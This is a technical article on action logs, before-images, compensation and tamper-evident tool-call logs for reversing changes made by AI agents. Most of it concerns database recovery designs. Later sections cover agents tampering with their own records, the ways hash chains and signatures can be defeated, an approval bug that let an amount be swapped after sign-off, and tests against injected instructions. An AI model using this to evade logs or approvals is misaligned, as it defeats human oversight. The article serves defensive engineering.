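# Action logs and provenance tracking for reconstructing and reversing what an AI agent changed

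## What a record of an agent's changes must contain

Action logs and provenance records let people work out what an AI agent did to the systems it could access. An action log lists operations in the order they ran. A provenance record links a piece of data to the activity that produced it and to the data that activity used. Engineers kept both for databases, file systems and scientific workflows long before language models existed. These records matter more once an agent can change live files and business data, because one agent can make hundreds of changes in a single run, some of them wrong, while colleagues and other programs keep working on the same data.

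An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model, which only produces text, writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function such as editing a file or running a shell command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result. One run of the loop is a session, and the harness's record of its messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory.

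A trajectory therefore records requests and replies. A call's effect is separate, and consists of the change it makes to state outside the model. Zhong and colleagues point out that different commands can have the same effect, and that one command can have different effects depending on its arguments and surroundings. Their example is `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. If one of the libraries involved is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and alter the user's shell settings, but a log of commands would contain only `cargo build`. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about servers. A command that submits a new configuration to a cluster sets off further changes as the cluster adjusts itself, and these do not appear in the command's arguments.

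For undoing changes, *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. Anyone can roll back the context by cutting off its end, but this doesn't undo changes to the world, which can be only partly reversed, depending on the action.

### An invented session

The following session is fictional. A retailer tells its agent to cut 12 prices by 10%. The agent then does five things:

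- (a) It edits `pricing.yaml`, a settings file, with the harness's file-editing tool.
- (b) It runs a Python script that rewrites two CSV files (tables stored as plain text) and deletes a folder.
- (c) It cuts the prices in 40 rows of the product database, 28 of them wrongly.
- (d) It changes the policy of one storage bucket through a cloud provider's API. A bucket is a container for files, and its policy sets who may read and write them.
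- (e) It emails two suppliers.

Later a member of staff edits 3 of the 28 wrong rows, and a nightly job copies all 40 prices into a sales report.

The trajectory records (a) well and (b) poorly. It contains the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. If the script printed only "done", a reader can learn about the two CSV files and the missing folder only by reading the code and working out what it would have done to the files as they were that day.

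### Three kinds of recovery

Write *s* for the state before the session, *m* for the agent's unwanted changes and *n* for everything that others changed afterwards. The retailer's systems now stand at *n*(*m*(*s*)). (The 12 correct price cuts are not part of *m*, since nobody wants them gone.)

Restoring a whole snapshot, a complete earlier copy of a folder, disk or database, recovers *s* without requiring any knowledge of what the agent did, but it discards *n*. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this on small text files that an agent had edited and a second writer had sometimes changed afterwards. Restoring the old file erased the second writer's work whenever there was any. A guard that restores only files unchanged since the agent's edit kept the later work, but also left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares versions of the text to remove only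 the agent's part, succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and made no change when they were on the same line. The experiment used four test files and no simultaneous writing, so it shows that later work can be lost but not how often this would happen.

In a worse case from the database test, an agent creates a table, someone else adds a row to it, and the undo drops the table. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, but the added row is gone, so comparing the database with its starting state is the wrong way to test whether the undo succeeded.

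Targeted reversal aims at *n*(*s*), where the chosen changes of one session are removed and everyone else's work stays. Papers differ somewhat on what this means. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data through its operations, defines the target as what "would have happened" if the operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the earlier change is removed and the effects of later valid changes survive.

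The two definitions treat the sales report differently. Under the first, the report needs correcting because the nightly job would have copied the old prices if the agent hadn't made its mistake. Under the second, the report could count as a later change to preserve, even though its prices are wrong. The first is surely closer to what the retailer wants, but nobody can apply it to changes made by people. The employee who edited three prices may have done so only because the agent's figures looked odd, and a log can't record what she would have done otherwise.

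The third kind is compensation, which offsets an effect when the old state can't be restored. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it in *Sagas* for long database transactions. The system runs the transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, and if the sequence breaks off, compensating transactions amend the part already done. For example, cancelling a flight booking must subtract one from the count of reserved seats rather than restore the count from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked in between. The line between compensation and ordinary undo is not sharp. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* places traditional undo at one end of a range and actions written for a particular application at the other.

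The retailer can only compensate for the two emails, by sending a correction. A message that a supplier has read cannot become unread, as Vanlightly observes in *Remediation*. Other outside services vary in how much they can undo. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a shell that takes instructions in plain language, predicts that some would support undo only within a time limit, some would reverse an action but not the payment for it, and some would offer nothing. A refund command is therefore weak evidence that an action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further step leads to a state that the responsible party accepts, at a cost that is bounded and knowable in advance.

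### What targeted reversal needs

The record must list every object the agent changed, the order of the changes, and the session that made them. For each object, it must also include either the state before the change or a valid operation to undo it, and a way to check whether the object has changed since.

The write set is every object (file, row, resource or message) that the session created, changed or deleted. A damaged object missing from it stays damaged because nobody knows to look for it. Tracking only the project folder can miss such objects. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing file access. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope they could establish, 42% did harm outside the project.

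Lyu and colleagues rely on whoever builds a tool to declare its write set, the objects that the tool writes. Sah and colleagues also start from a declaration, but they check it against the difference in state before and after the tool runs, together with the effects traced during execution. Their check caught all 300 deliberately incomplete declarations in a test and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. This is a strong result, but the check covers only the state that their harness models, which excludes scripts that start other processes or use the network.

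A before-image is a saved copy of an object's value just before a change. It must be saved before the change overwrites the old value, which can't be worked out from the new one. For example, if a timeout is now 60, there is no way to tell from that value that it used to be 30. If the object did not exist before the change, the record must include that fact so that reversing the change deletes the object. An inverse operation can replace the before-image if it reliably restores the old state, as adding 5 reverses subtracting 5.

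How finely the before-images divide the data greatly affects whether one change can be reversed without losing later ones. Sah and colleagues ran 300 tasks in which one change to a harness preceded a second, legitimate one, and recovery had to remove only the first. Full snapshots failed in every task by construction, because restoring the state before the first change also removes the second. Saving the old values of only the affected parts succeeded in all 300 when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when it was inside the same container, such as another item in the same list. The retailer faces the same problem if it records the whole price table as one object. Restoring the old table would erase the three manual edits, whereas restoring single rows would preserve them.

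Order matters when changes build on one another. If the agent had run its price cut twice, a price of 100 would have gone to 90 and then to 81, leaving two before-images, 100 and 90. Restoring them from last to first returns the price to 100, but restoring them from first to last leaves it at 90, which is wrong but looks plausible. Order also matters for folders, because a repair must recreate a deleted folder before it can put files back into it.

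Attribution separates the agent's changes from everyone else's. It usually relies on a session identifier, a value that marks every record produced by one agent run. Ordinary version histories lack this identifier. Zhong and colleagues note that file systems which keep old versions of each file do not group them by session, and that snapshots of a folder mix the changes of all writers. If the agent and the employee use the same database account, the account name does not distinguish their price edits either.

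Finally, the record needs the after-image (the value just after the change) or at least a fingerprint computed from it, which is enough to detect a later change but not to restore a value. Before writing back an old value, the repair has to check that the object still holds what the agent left there, so that it doesn't overwrite later work. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, logs one line per tool call, with fingerprints of the files that the call read and wrote.

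For databases, Waghmare and Sufi tested a reverse update that applies only where the row still contains the agent's value. It restored the target row when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the update matched no row, so the newer value stayed. In the retailer's case, this kind of update would revert 25 of the 28 wrong prices and leave 3 for a person to decide.

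Even a record with all five may not be enough to restore the earlier state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi add two conditions that don't depend on the log. Whoever carries out the repair must already have the authority to write the old state back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the agent's new bucket policy made the files public, reapplying the old policy makes the bucket private again but doesn't recover the files that strangers downloaded in the meantime.

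### Recovery without a record

In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that rollback depends on a handle recorded at the moment of action, so a field that does not record one cannot implement rollback "even in principle". They found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they coded, and that count combines reverting an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world.

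The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a backup made for other reasons can restore a database without any record of the agent's actions. Vanlightly recounts a case in which a user recovered his database through a rollback that the agent had said was impossible. But restoring a backup also erases everyone's later work, which for the retailer means the three manual edits and any orders taken since the backup.

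Comparing two snapshots is more useful than restoring one because it identifies every object that differs, with its old and present values. But it shows only the net changes by all writers together. For the three rows the employee edited, it would show the original price and her price but not the agent's price in between, and it would not distinguish her edits from the agent's 25 remaining errors. It would also omit the emails.

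More frequent snapshots narrow the gap. Cline's *Checkpoints*, a feature of a coding agent, saves the project's files after every tool use, including shell commands, so comparing consecutive snapshots shows what changed during a single step. But the snapshot also includes anything another person saved in the project folder during that step. The comparison identifies the agent's changes only if the agent works alone on a private copy. The claim therefore holds for reversing specific changes on shared systems, which is the harder and more useful case, but not for recovery in general.

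### Places to record

No single component handles all five steps of the retailer's session. The harness is the natural first choice because every tool call passes through it, but it can record only the effects of its own tools. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the rewind function covers edits by the built-in file tools but not files changed by shell commands or edits by most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). It also doesn't normally cover changes by people or other sessions. OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has an operation log that stores each file's content before the change, and this log has the same limit. To capture changes outside the log, OpenDev also takes a hidden snapshot of the project folder at each step that modifies files.

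Recording changes in the file system also captures those the script makes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sits between the agent and the disk and journals every change, along with what it replaced, whichever program made it. Another reason to move the record away from the agent is that the agent may otherwise be able to tamper with it. Git, the standard version-control tool, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-protected traces.

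| Place | What a record there can hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | All five requests, in order, with the session identifier; old and new text of `pricing.yaml` | The files the script changed; later edits by staff |
| Operating system | Every file that any local process changed or deleted, including the two CSV files and the folder | Row changes inside a remote database; the meaning of traffic to cloud services |
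| Database | All 40 row changes and the 3 manual edits, with old values if the database is set up to keep them | The agent session behind a connection, unless the client passes an identifier; anything in files |
| Hosted service | The policy change or the sent email, with account and time | Often the previous setting; the agent's session; what recipients did next |

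## Recording the old value or recording the command

A log entry can hold the command ("cut these prices by 10%") or the values before and after the change ("row 17, price, was 9.95, now 8.96"). *Taurus* (2020), a paper on database logs, calls these command logging and data logging. Data logging is also called physical logging. Papers differ on what "logical logging" means. *Fast Failure Recovery for Main-Memory DBMSs on Multicores* (2016) uses it for a log with entries for individual rows, while *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases* (Malviya, 2012) describes command logging as an extreme form of logical logging. A log described as logical therefore may or may not keep old values, and the only way to find out is to look at an entry.

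Databases keep logs mainly to recover from crashes. Recovery moves the database forward from an older state on disk to the latest one, and either kind of log can do that. Undoing an agent's change means moving backward, which a command log supports only for some commands.

### When a command can be inverted

Someone who has only a command and the state it produced can recover the starting state if and only if no two possible starting states give the same result. Landauer used the same condition for computing devices in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), calling a device logically irreversible if its output "does not uniquely define the inputs".

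The retailer's price cut fails this test. Ten percent off 9.95 is 8.955, and ten percent off 9.96 is 8.964. Both round to 8.96, so the command log cannot show which price to restore. Running the command backward is worse, because 8.96 divided by 0.9 rounds to 9.96, a plausible price that is wrong for any item that originally cost 9.95.

If half a cent rounds up, the clash affects every pair of neighbouring prices ending in 5 and 6, and no others. A shop whose prices all end in 9 could safely reverse the cut by division, but a single item at 9.95 would be restored to the wrong price without causing an error. Whether a command can be inverted therefore depends on which starting states are possible, so anyone relying on inversion has to know the data.

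When several starting states lead to the same result, the log must store enough information to tell them apart. For a price of 8.96, one bit is enough. For *k* candidates it takes log₂ *k* bits, rounded up, and a full before-image always suffices. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, made the same point about computers, arguing that a reversible machine must be able to save its input in order to run computations whose output does not determine the input. For a script with thousands of steps, a repair needs only the contents of each file before the script started.

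Deletion, overwriting and "set to zero" are the extreme cases, because every starting value gives the same result. Landauer's example is an operation that sets a bit to one whatever it was before. The command that deleted the retailer's folder may name the folder, but it does not include the contents of the files inside, so the log must store all of them.

A command can also leave it unclear which objects it changed. Suppose the agent had taken 10% off every product priced at 9.00 or more. An item that cost 9.50 now costs 8.55, so running the same selection again would miss it. *Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation* (Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto, 1999) handles this by using one bit for each "if" in a program to record which branch was taken. The programs are simulations that run ahead on guesses and must undo the wrong ones. The paper divides operations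 into constructive ones, such as adding or swapping, which need no history to undo, and destructive ones, such as plain assignment, which need the old value. It counts multiplication as constructive, with special treatment for zero and overflow, but the price cut shows that rounding needs special treatment too.

Addition is the most useful invertible command because subtracting the same amount keeps everyone else's changes, as with the seat count in the flight-booking example. Suppose the stock count is 50, an agent wrongly adds 5, and a customer then buys 3, leaving 52. Subtracting 5 gives the correct count, 47. This works only if the original addition didn't hit an upper limit and all later changes were also additions or subtractions. If the count were capped at 52, the agent's addition would have raised it by only 2, so subtracting 5 would remove too much. If an employee had since counted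 the shelf and typed in 47, subtracting 5 would change the correct count to 42.

If an agent renames `a` to `b`, renaming `b` back to `a` undoes the change only if `b` is still the same file, nobody has created a new `a`, and no file called `b` existed before the agent's rename. The last condition matters because on Unix-like systems a rename normally replaces an existing file of that name, and the recorded command doesn't contain the replaced file's contents.

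### Undo records, and undoing after a crash

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes the standard design for a log that can both repeat and reverse changes. It works on transactions, which are groups of changes that a database applies completely or not at all. Each log record usually has a redo part for repeating a change and an undo part for reversing it. Either part can contain values or an operation such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15". For additions and subtractions, recording the operation and the amount is enough.

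ARIES uses write-ahead logging, which requires the undo part of a log record to be in durable storage before the changed data replaces the old data there. An agent's recorder should likewise save the before-image to disk before the change happens, in case of a crash in between.

A system that records operations instead of values has to know exactly which operations have already taken effect. Subtracting 5 from a field twice gives the wrong result, whereas writing 50 into it twice is harmless. ARIES gives each log record a higher sequence number than the last and stamps each page (a block of stored data) with the number of the latest record applied to it. After a crash, it repeats a logged change only if the page's number is lower than the record's.

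A crash can also interrupt the undo itself. ARIES handles this by logging each undo step as a compensation log record, which describes the reversing change and points to the next change still to undo. Suppose a transaction makes changes 1, 2 and 3 and then starts to roll back. The database undoes change 3 and writes compensation record 3′, which points to change 2. Then the machine crashes. If 3′ reached durable storage, the restart goes as follows:

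1. The database repeats every logged change that had not reached the disk, including changes by unfinished transactions and the reversal in 3′.
2. It finds 3′ as the transaction's latest record and follows its pointer to change 2.
3. It undoes change 2 and writes 2′, then undoes change 1 and writes 1′.

The database never undoes change 3 twice and never undoes 3′. If each change needs only one reversal, three changes produce three compensation records no matter how often the machine crashes. Some earlier systems lacked this property. According to Mohan and colleagues, IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times, and DB2 could also undo its own undo steps, which caused severe problems for customers. A program repairing an agent's stock adjustments would run the same risk if it stopped halfway and someone simply restarted it.

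ARIES rolls back unfinished transactions, but people usually discover an agent's mistakes after the commit. Talius, Dhamankar and colleagues (2012), in *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query*, extended a prototype of Microsoft SQL Server to work backward through committed changes. The existing log contained most of what they needed. However, compensation records and the deletions logged when the database moves rows between pages had no undo information, and reusing a page erased its previous contents. They added the missing data and let users choose how long to keep the log, such as 24 hours.

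They also decided against undoing whole transactions, because transactions that depend on one another must be undone in reverse order of completion. Their system instead rewinds individual pages to produce a read-only view of the past, from which the user copies the lost rows. This recovers old values well, but the user still has to reconcile them with the current data.

### Replaying commands from an old snapshot

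Even if a command can't be reversed, a system can rerun it from an earlier copy of the data. VoltDB, a database that keeps its data in memory, recovers from crashes by restoring its last snapshot and rerunning the commands logged since then. VoltDB's *Chapter 15. Command Logging and Recovery* describes the log as recording "the invocations, not the consequences" of transactions. Malviya notes that VoltDB still keeps a temporary undo log in memory while a transaction runs, in case it has to cancel the transaction partway.

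For targeted reversal, the retailer could restore a snapshot from before the session and replay everyone's commands except the agent's. In principle this gives *n*(*s*), the state in which only the agent's changes are missing. The replay would have to include a corrected command for the 12 price cuts that the retailer wanted. It would also repair the sales report, because the nightly job would run again on the right prices.

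The method requires a log of everybody's commands, and each command has to behave as it did the first time. Many don't:

- A script that deletes files older than 30 days will delete different files next week, because it reads the clock.
- A job that picks random customers for a survey will pick other customers.
- A program that asks a supplier's server for current prices will get today's prices, or no answer at all.

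VoltDB's *Chapter 5. Designing Stored Procedures to Access the Database* describes functions that programmers can use in place of the usual clock and random number generator. These functions derive the time and random values from the transaction's identifier, so a replay gets the same ones. Ordinary programs don't use such functions, but an engineering post by Cockroach Labs, a database company, describes intercepting a program's requests to the operating system and replacing the answers, which can make the clock predictable without changing the program. The recorder has to save network responses and supply them again during the replay, so the log ends up containing a good deal more than commands.

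Concurrent writers also make order a problem. If one command cuts a price of 10.00 by 10% and another adds 1.00, the result is 10.00 in that order and 9.90 in the other. *The Case for Determinism in Database Systems* explains that traditional ways of running transactions concurrently are not deterministic, so copies of a database can diverge unless the system takes special care. Replaying logged values depends less on order. The system in *Fast Failure Recovery* can replay them newest first, but it has to replay commands in the order in which the transactions committed.

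Even replaying transactions in commit order can be wrong. Malviya requires the replay order to be equivalent to the order in which the transactions took effect. Commit order meets this requirement under strict two-phase locking, where a transaction holds its locks until it ends. It isn't guaranteed to under serializable snapshot isolation, where transactions read from a fixed snapshot and the database cancels those that conflict.

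Even a perfect replay can produce incorrect sales records. Suppose a customer bought an item for 8.96, a price the agent had set by mistake. If the order command looks up the price, replaying it without the agent's change records a sale at 9.95, which is not what the customer paid. The replay might also send a second confirmation email. The retailer would do better to run the replay on an isolated copy and use the result only for comparison with the live data.

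### What the old values cost

The main argument for command logs is their size. Assume a command of 100 bytes, rows of 200 bytes, and 8 bytes each for a row's key and its old price:

| What the log keeps | One million rows | The agent's 40 rows |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 100 bytes | 100 bytes |
| Key and old price | 16 MB | 640 bytes |
| The whole old row | 200 MB | 8 kB |

Full before-images of a million rows take two million times as much space as the command, but for the retailer's 40 rows the difference is too small to matter.

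Malviya compared the two kinds of logging on a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's order system. Command logging wrote 50 to 170 bytes per transaction. A version of ARIES adapted for in-memory databases wrote 70 to 240 bytes per changed row, or about ten times as much per transaction. Malviya's design can leave out before-images (the old values), which would nearly halve a record, so a log meant for reversal could be larger. Command logging also allowed about 1.5 times as many transactions per second, but replay after a crash took about 1.5 times as long.

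The speed advantage of recording commands matters little for agents. It appeared when each processor core was handling about 4,000 transactions per second. When Malviya added 10 milliseconds of computation to every transaction, the difference in throughput fell below 2%. An agent usually takes far longer than that to choose its next action, so saving the old values will rarely slow it down noticeably. The old values still take up storage, but this becomes a serious problem only when a single action changes a great deal of data.

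Several hybrids reduce that overhead. One keeps before-images only for destructive operations, as Carothers and colleagues do. In their model of a network queue with a 100-place buffer, two stored bits replaced a copy of 103 variables, and on some models the simulation ran up to six times as fast. But they had the source code and a compiler to separate destructive operations from constructive ones. A harness that receives an arbitrary shell command has neither, and if it misclassifies a destructive command as constructive, the old value is lost. It should therefore save the old value unless there is good reason to believe the command can be inverted.

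A log can also store differences instead of full copies, such as the changed columns of a row or the changed lines of a file. Malviya found that this made log records much smaller for tables with many columns. But a difference is useful only together with the version it applies to. If each version is stored only as a difference from the next, losing one difference makes every older version unrecoverable.

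Content-addressed storage files each piece of content under its fingerprint, so identical files share one stored copy and a log entry needs only the short fingerprint. Git stores files this way. If the retailer's deleted folder contained ten copies of the same catalogue, the store would keep one. Changing one character in a large file gives it a new fingerprint, so the store needs a second full copy unless it also splits files into pieces or compresses similar versions together. The store must keep content for as long as the log refers to it, so cleanup jobs have to check the log before deleting anything.

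## Append-only logs of tool calls

A saved old value helps a repair only if a record shows which call replaced it. An append-only log of tool calls can provide that record. Programs can add entries to the log but can't change or remove them. If the harness also writes each entry before it runs the call, the log serves an agent as a write-ahead log serves a database.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the retailer's agent asks for a new bucket policy that lets anyone read the files. A careful harness would proceed as follows:

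1. It reads the current policy, saves a copy, and appends an intention entry describing the requested change. It waits until the storage confirms that the entry would survive a crash.
2. A person or a checking program approves the call, and the harness appends the approval.
3. The harness sends the request to the cloud provider.
4. The harness appends the provider's reply as a result entry.

The result needs its own entry because nobody can go back and complete the first one. A shared call identifier connects them. Taken together, the entries for this call might contain:

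| Field | Value | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | `s-4127` | Finds everything else the same run did |
| Call identifier | `c-0031` | Connects intention, approval and result |
| Full arguments | "Set bucket policy", with the whole text of the new policy | Shows what the agent left there, so that a repair can detect later changes |
| Target object | Bucket `catalogue-images`, with its account and region | Adds the bucket to the write set |
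| Credential used | Service account `pricing-agent` (the name, never the secret key) | Shows which permissions the call had, and helps find it in the provider's own log |
| Before-image reference | Fingerprint `9f2c…` of the saved old policy | Finds the text to put back |
| Result | Success, provider's request number `7QX2` | Confirms that the change happened |
| Time | Intention 14:07:31, result 14:07:32 | Places the call among other people's changes |

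Approval can take hours, and a colleague may change the policy in the meantime. The harness should therefore read the policy again just before sending the request and log a new reference if it has changed. Otherwise a repair would restore a policy that was already out of date.

Some recorders keep only a fingerprint of the arguments or results, and someone repairing the agent's changes can't recover the original text from it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that does this by default for some kinds of tool.

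An approval must cover the exact arguments of the call. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports a bug in Arslan's own system, which records the decision to allow an action before letting the action take effect. Janus had tied each approval to an attempt at a step, but not to the proposed amount. In a test, a person approved 100, the agent's side replaced it with 1,000,000, and Janus accepted the old approval. Every entry was well formed, so an audit that checked each decision separately found nothing wrong. Janus now locks the proposal when it asks for approval, although Arslan's first version of this fix could be bypassed in five ways.

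### When the result is missing

If the harness crashes partway through a call and the last log entry is the intention, the call never ran, because the harness carries out only approved calls. If the last entry is the approval, the log doesn't show whether the call ran. The request may never have been sent, it may still be in progress, or the provider may have carried it out just before the crash. A timeout creates the same uncertainty. *RetryBench* (2026), which tests how models handle such timeouts, points out that a retry completes the task if the request was never sent but creates a duplicate in the other two cases.

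Setting the bucket policy again is harmless unless someone else has changed it in between, but a retried email could reach the suppliers twice.

In a database, ARIES prevents such repeats by stamping pages with record numbers. The closest equivalent for an outside service is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request. The service stores the key and takes no further action if another request arrives with the same key.

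*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the action's type and content, and a rounded time. The harness should store this key with the intention. If it recomputes the key after a crash, the rounded time or the model's wording of the email may have changed, and the service would then treat the retry as a new request. The call identifier in the log is a simpler choice because it stays the same.

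If the service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can check whether the effect exists. A positive result is usually conclusive, but a negative one may only mean that the request hasn't finished. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5's call to publish a LinkedIn post timed out. The agent listed the existing posts, published again and reported success, but the first request also went through late, leaving a duplicate. In another run, the agent included an idempotency key, and a retry without any check produced exactly one post.

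When a service has no record of an action, whether the harness can safely retry depends on what the service guarantees, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026). Suppose a mail service guarantees that it sends any accepted message within ten minutes and lists it as sent within one more. If a message is still missing from the list after 11 minutes, it was never sent, and the harness can safely try again. Without such limits, no wait is long enough to rule out that the message was or will be sent. A service may also delete idempotency keys after a while, and a retry is then as risky as one without a key.

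The preprint's recovery program keeps a list of every state the outside systems could be in, given the replies so far. It rejects any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those states, however unlikely. It then looks up to six decisions ahead to choose among the remaining actions, which can be to query, wait, write, compensate or hand the case to a person.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 37 simulated cases. The planner completed 28 of them, but so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with a fixed set of rules, but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time instead of 0.14. Each method handed six of its nine unresolved cases to a person.

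Two locally run language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, then proposed the actions in 29 of the cases. The models completed 9 of 58 runs when they received only the evidence, and 30 of 58 when they also received the planner's recommendation. The safety check blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the recommendation and 123 with it.

These results suggest that ordinary code should make this decision. The fixed rules must have completed at least 20 of those 29 cases. Each model completed 15 even with advice, though the models were allowed fewer attempts. All the success rates are probably higher than the method would achieve in practice, because the program knew in advance every delay and outcome that could occur, and real services don't provide that information.

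### LogAct: an agent built around its log

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a design from Meta, go further and run the whole agent through a log. They divide the harness into four kinds of component:

- The Driver calls the language model and appends its output, along with any action it proposes, as an intention.
- Voters check the intention and append votes. A Voter can apply fixed rules or use a language model.
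- The Decider counts the votes and appends either a commit or an abort.
- The Executor carries out committed intentions and appends the results.

Every entry has a type, a position in the log and a time. The types include votes, commits, the model's inputs, messages from users, and changes to the voting policy. Permissions apply to each type separately, so the Executor, which runs code written by the model, can't append a vote or a commit. It also runs in a sandbox that prevents it from reaching the Voters or the Decider.

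Logging all this takes little storage. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was the harness's standing instructions to the model.

Only one of the three versions the team built has the full separation. The experiments mainly used Claude Code and an internal harness, with the Driver and the Executor running together.

The team tested the Voters on a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. A Voter with fixed rules cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%, but also cut completion of legitimate tasks from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second Voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4% without letting more attacks through. The 1.4% figure is probably too low, since the team derived the rules from the same model's runs.

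#### Why the standard methods don't carry over

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that each established way of recovering from a crash assumes something that isn't true of agents:

| Method | How it recovers | What it assumes | Why this fails for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead logging | Repeats or undoes the logged changes | Every change has a known format and a way to redo or undo it | An action can be any program the model writes |
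| Replicated state machine | Several machines run the same commands in the same order, so any of them can take over | Each machine has its own full copy of the data, and commands always give the same result | The agent changes outside systems that have no such copy, and the model's output varies |
| Checkpoints | Restores the last snapshot and reruns the work since then | The system can snapshot all the relevant state, and a rerun gives the same result | A snapshot of the outside systems might require stopping everyone else's work |
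| Durable workflows, such as Temporal and Restate | Saves the result of each step and reuses it after a restart | A developer has laid out the steps and their compensating actions in advance | The model chooses each step as it goes |

The objection to write-ahead logging holds for arbitrary code, but not for a harness tool that edits one file or sets one policy, because such a tool has a known format and an obvious undo. A harness can therefore use ordinary undo records for those tools and looser methods for scripts.

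#### Recovery by reading the log

After a crash, the Driver, the Voters and the Decider can rebuild their state from a snapshot and the log (the next section explains how). The Driver doesn't need to call the model again, because the log contains the model's earlier outputs.

The Executor can't recover this way, since rerunning its commands could repeat their effects. When it restarts, it appends a special result entry to record the restart. The Driver passes this entry to the model, which proposes how to inspect the log and the outside systems, then finish or undo the interrupted work. These proposals go through the Voters like any others. The old Executor may still be running, so the new one must either cut off the old one's access or rely on calls that are safe to repeat.

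LogAct normally allows only one unfinished intention at a time, so a crash leaves only one action in doubt. However, that action could be a script that changes thousands of files.

In the recovery experiment, an agent had to compute checksums (short values for detecting changes) for 2,000 folders. The team repeated the task until the eighth run took more than three minutes. They stopped that run after 1,184 folders and started a second agent, which was told to read the first one's intentions and continue without repeating work. The second agent spent 31 seconds inspecting the situation and testing faster code. It then finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds, about 290 times as fast per folder as the first agent.

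The speedup came from better code. The first agent's script had listed and sorted every file on a network drive, and the log let the second agent find this mistake. The log didn't show how many folders were finished, so the second agent counted the lines in the output file. Recovery was easy because each completed folder had left a line there and repeating a checksum does no harm. An agent interrupted while emailing suppliers might have neither advantage.

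Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it is "difficult to offer a binary guarantee" that the system will be in a clean state after a recovery that relies on a model's judgement. They offer hard guarantees only for well-defined properties that conventional code can check.

### Detecting changes to the log

Limiting access is the first defence against an agent that tampers with its own record. The harness's account should be able to add log entries but not edit or delete them, and the agent's tools should have no access to the log. If the agent's shell commands run under the same account as the harness, the agent can use the harness's credentials, so the log should be on another machine or at least under another account.

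A hash chain makes changes detectable if this fails. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the recorder computes one for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters the second entry in a four-entry log, that entry no longer matches *h*₂. Recomputing *h*₂ makes *h*₃ wrong, and correcting *h*₃ makes *h*₄ wrong. Removing or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

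Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from the second entry on. To prevent this, the recorder signs the latest fingerprint with a private key that the agent can't reach. Whoever holds the key can still write a false history. External anchoring addresses that by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If an auditor received *h*₄ at noon, nobody can later change the first four entries without causing a mismatch.

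Cutting entries off the end is harder to notice, because the remaining chain is still valid. Arslan found that the program for checking Janus's logs accepted a signed export with its last part missing. His tests had removed parts only from the middle. The program now checks a signed list of the export's parts, but to detect a missing end, an auditor has to require that list or already know the latest fingerprint.

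None of these methods reveals an event that nobody logged. If the agent's Python script had used its cloud credential to change a second bucket, no tool call for that change would have passed through the harness, and the chain would be intact without it. (Later sections cover effects hidden behind shell commands.)

A logging system can detect tampering and still miss events. In an evaluation by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering tested and recorded every expected model call and every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. But it scored only 0.652 out of 1 for completeness, measured against all the evidence that the ten test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet capture some kinds of event.

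Arslan stopped the main copy of Janus's log during writing and switched to a backup. The log lost one of 40 writes that Janus had already confirmed, but it still passed verification.

### Janus and NovaFabric compared

Janus can hold an action until its record is durable, so a recorder failure stops the action. NovaFabric instead lets the agent continue and counts the events it failed to record. Janus's approach is better for destructive calls because the agent can retry a delayed deletion later, while an unlogged deletion may be impossible to reverse. Letting the agent continue makes more sense for calls that only read data.

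| Feature | Janus | NovaFabric |
|---|---|---|
| Record stored before the effect | Works for tool calls through its MCP proxy; elsewhere depends on the client's cooperation | Not available; an optional "seal or abort" mode is planned |
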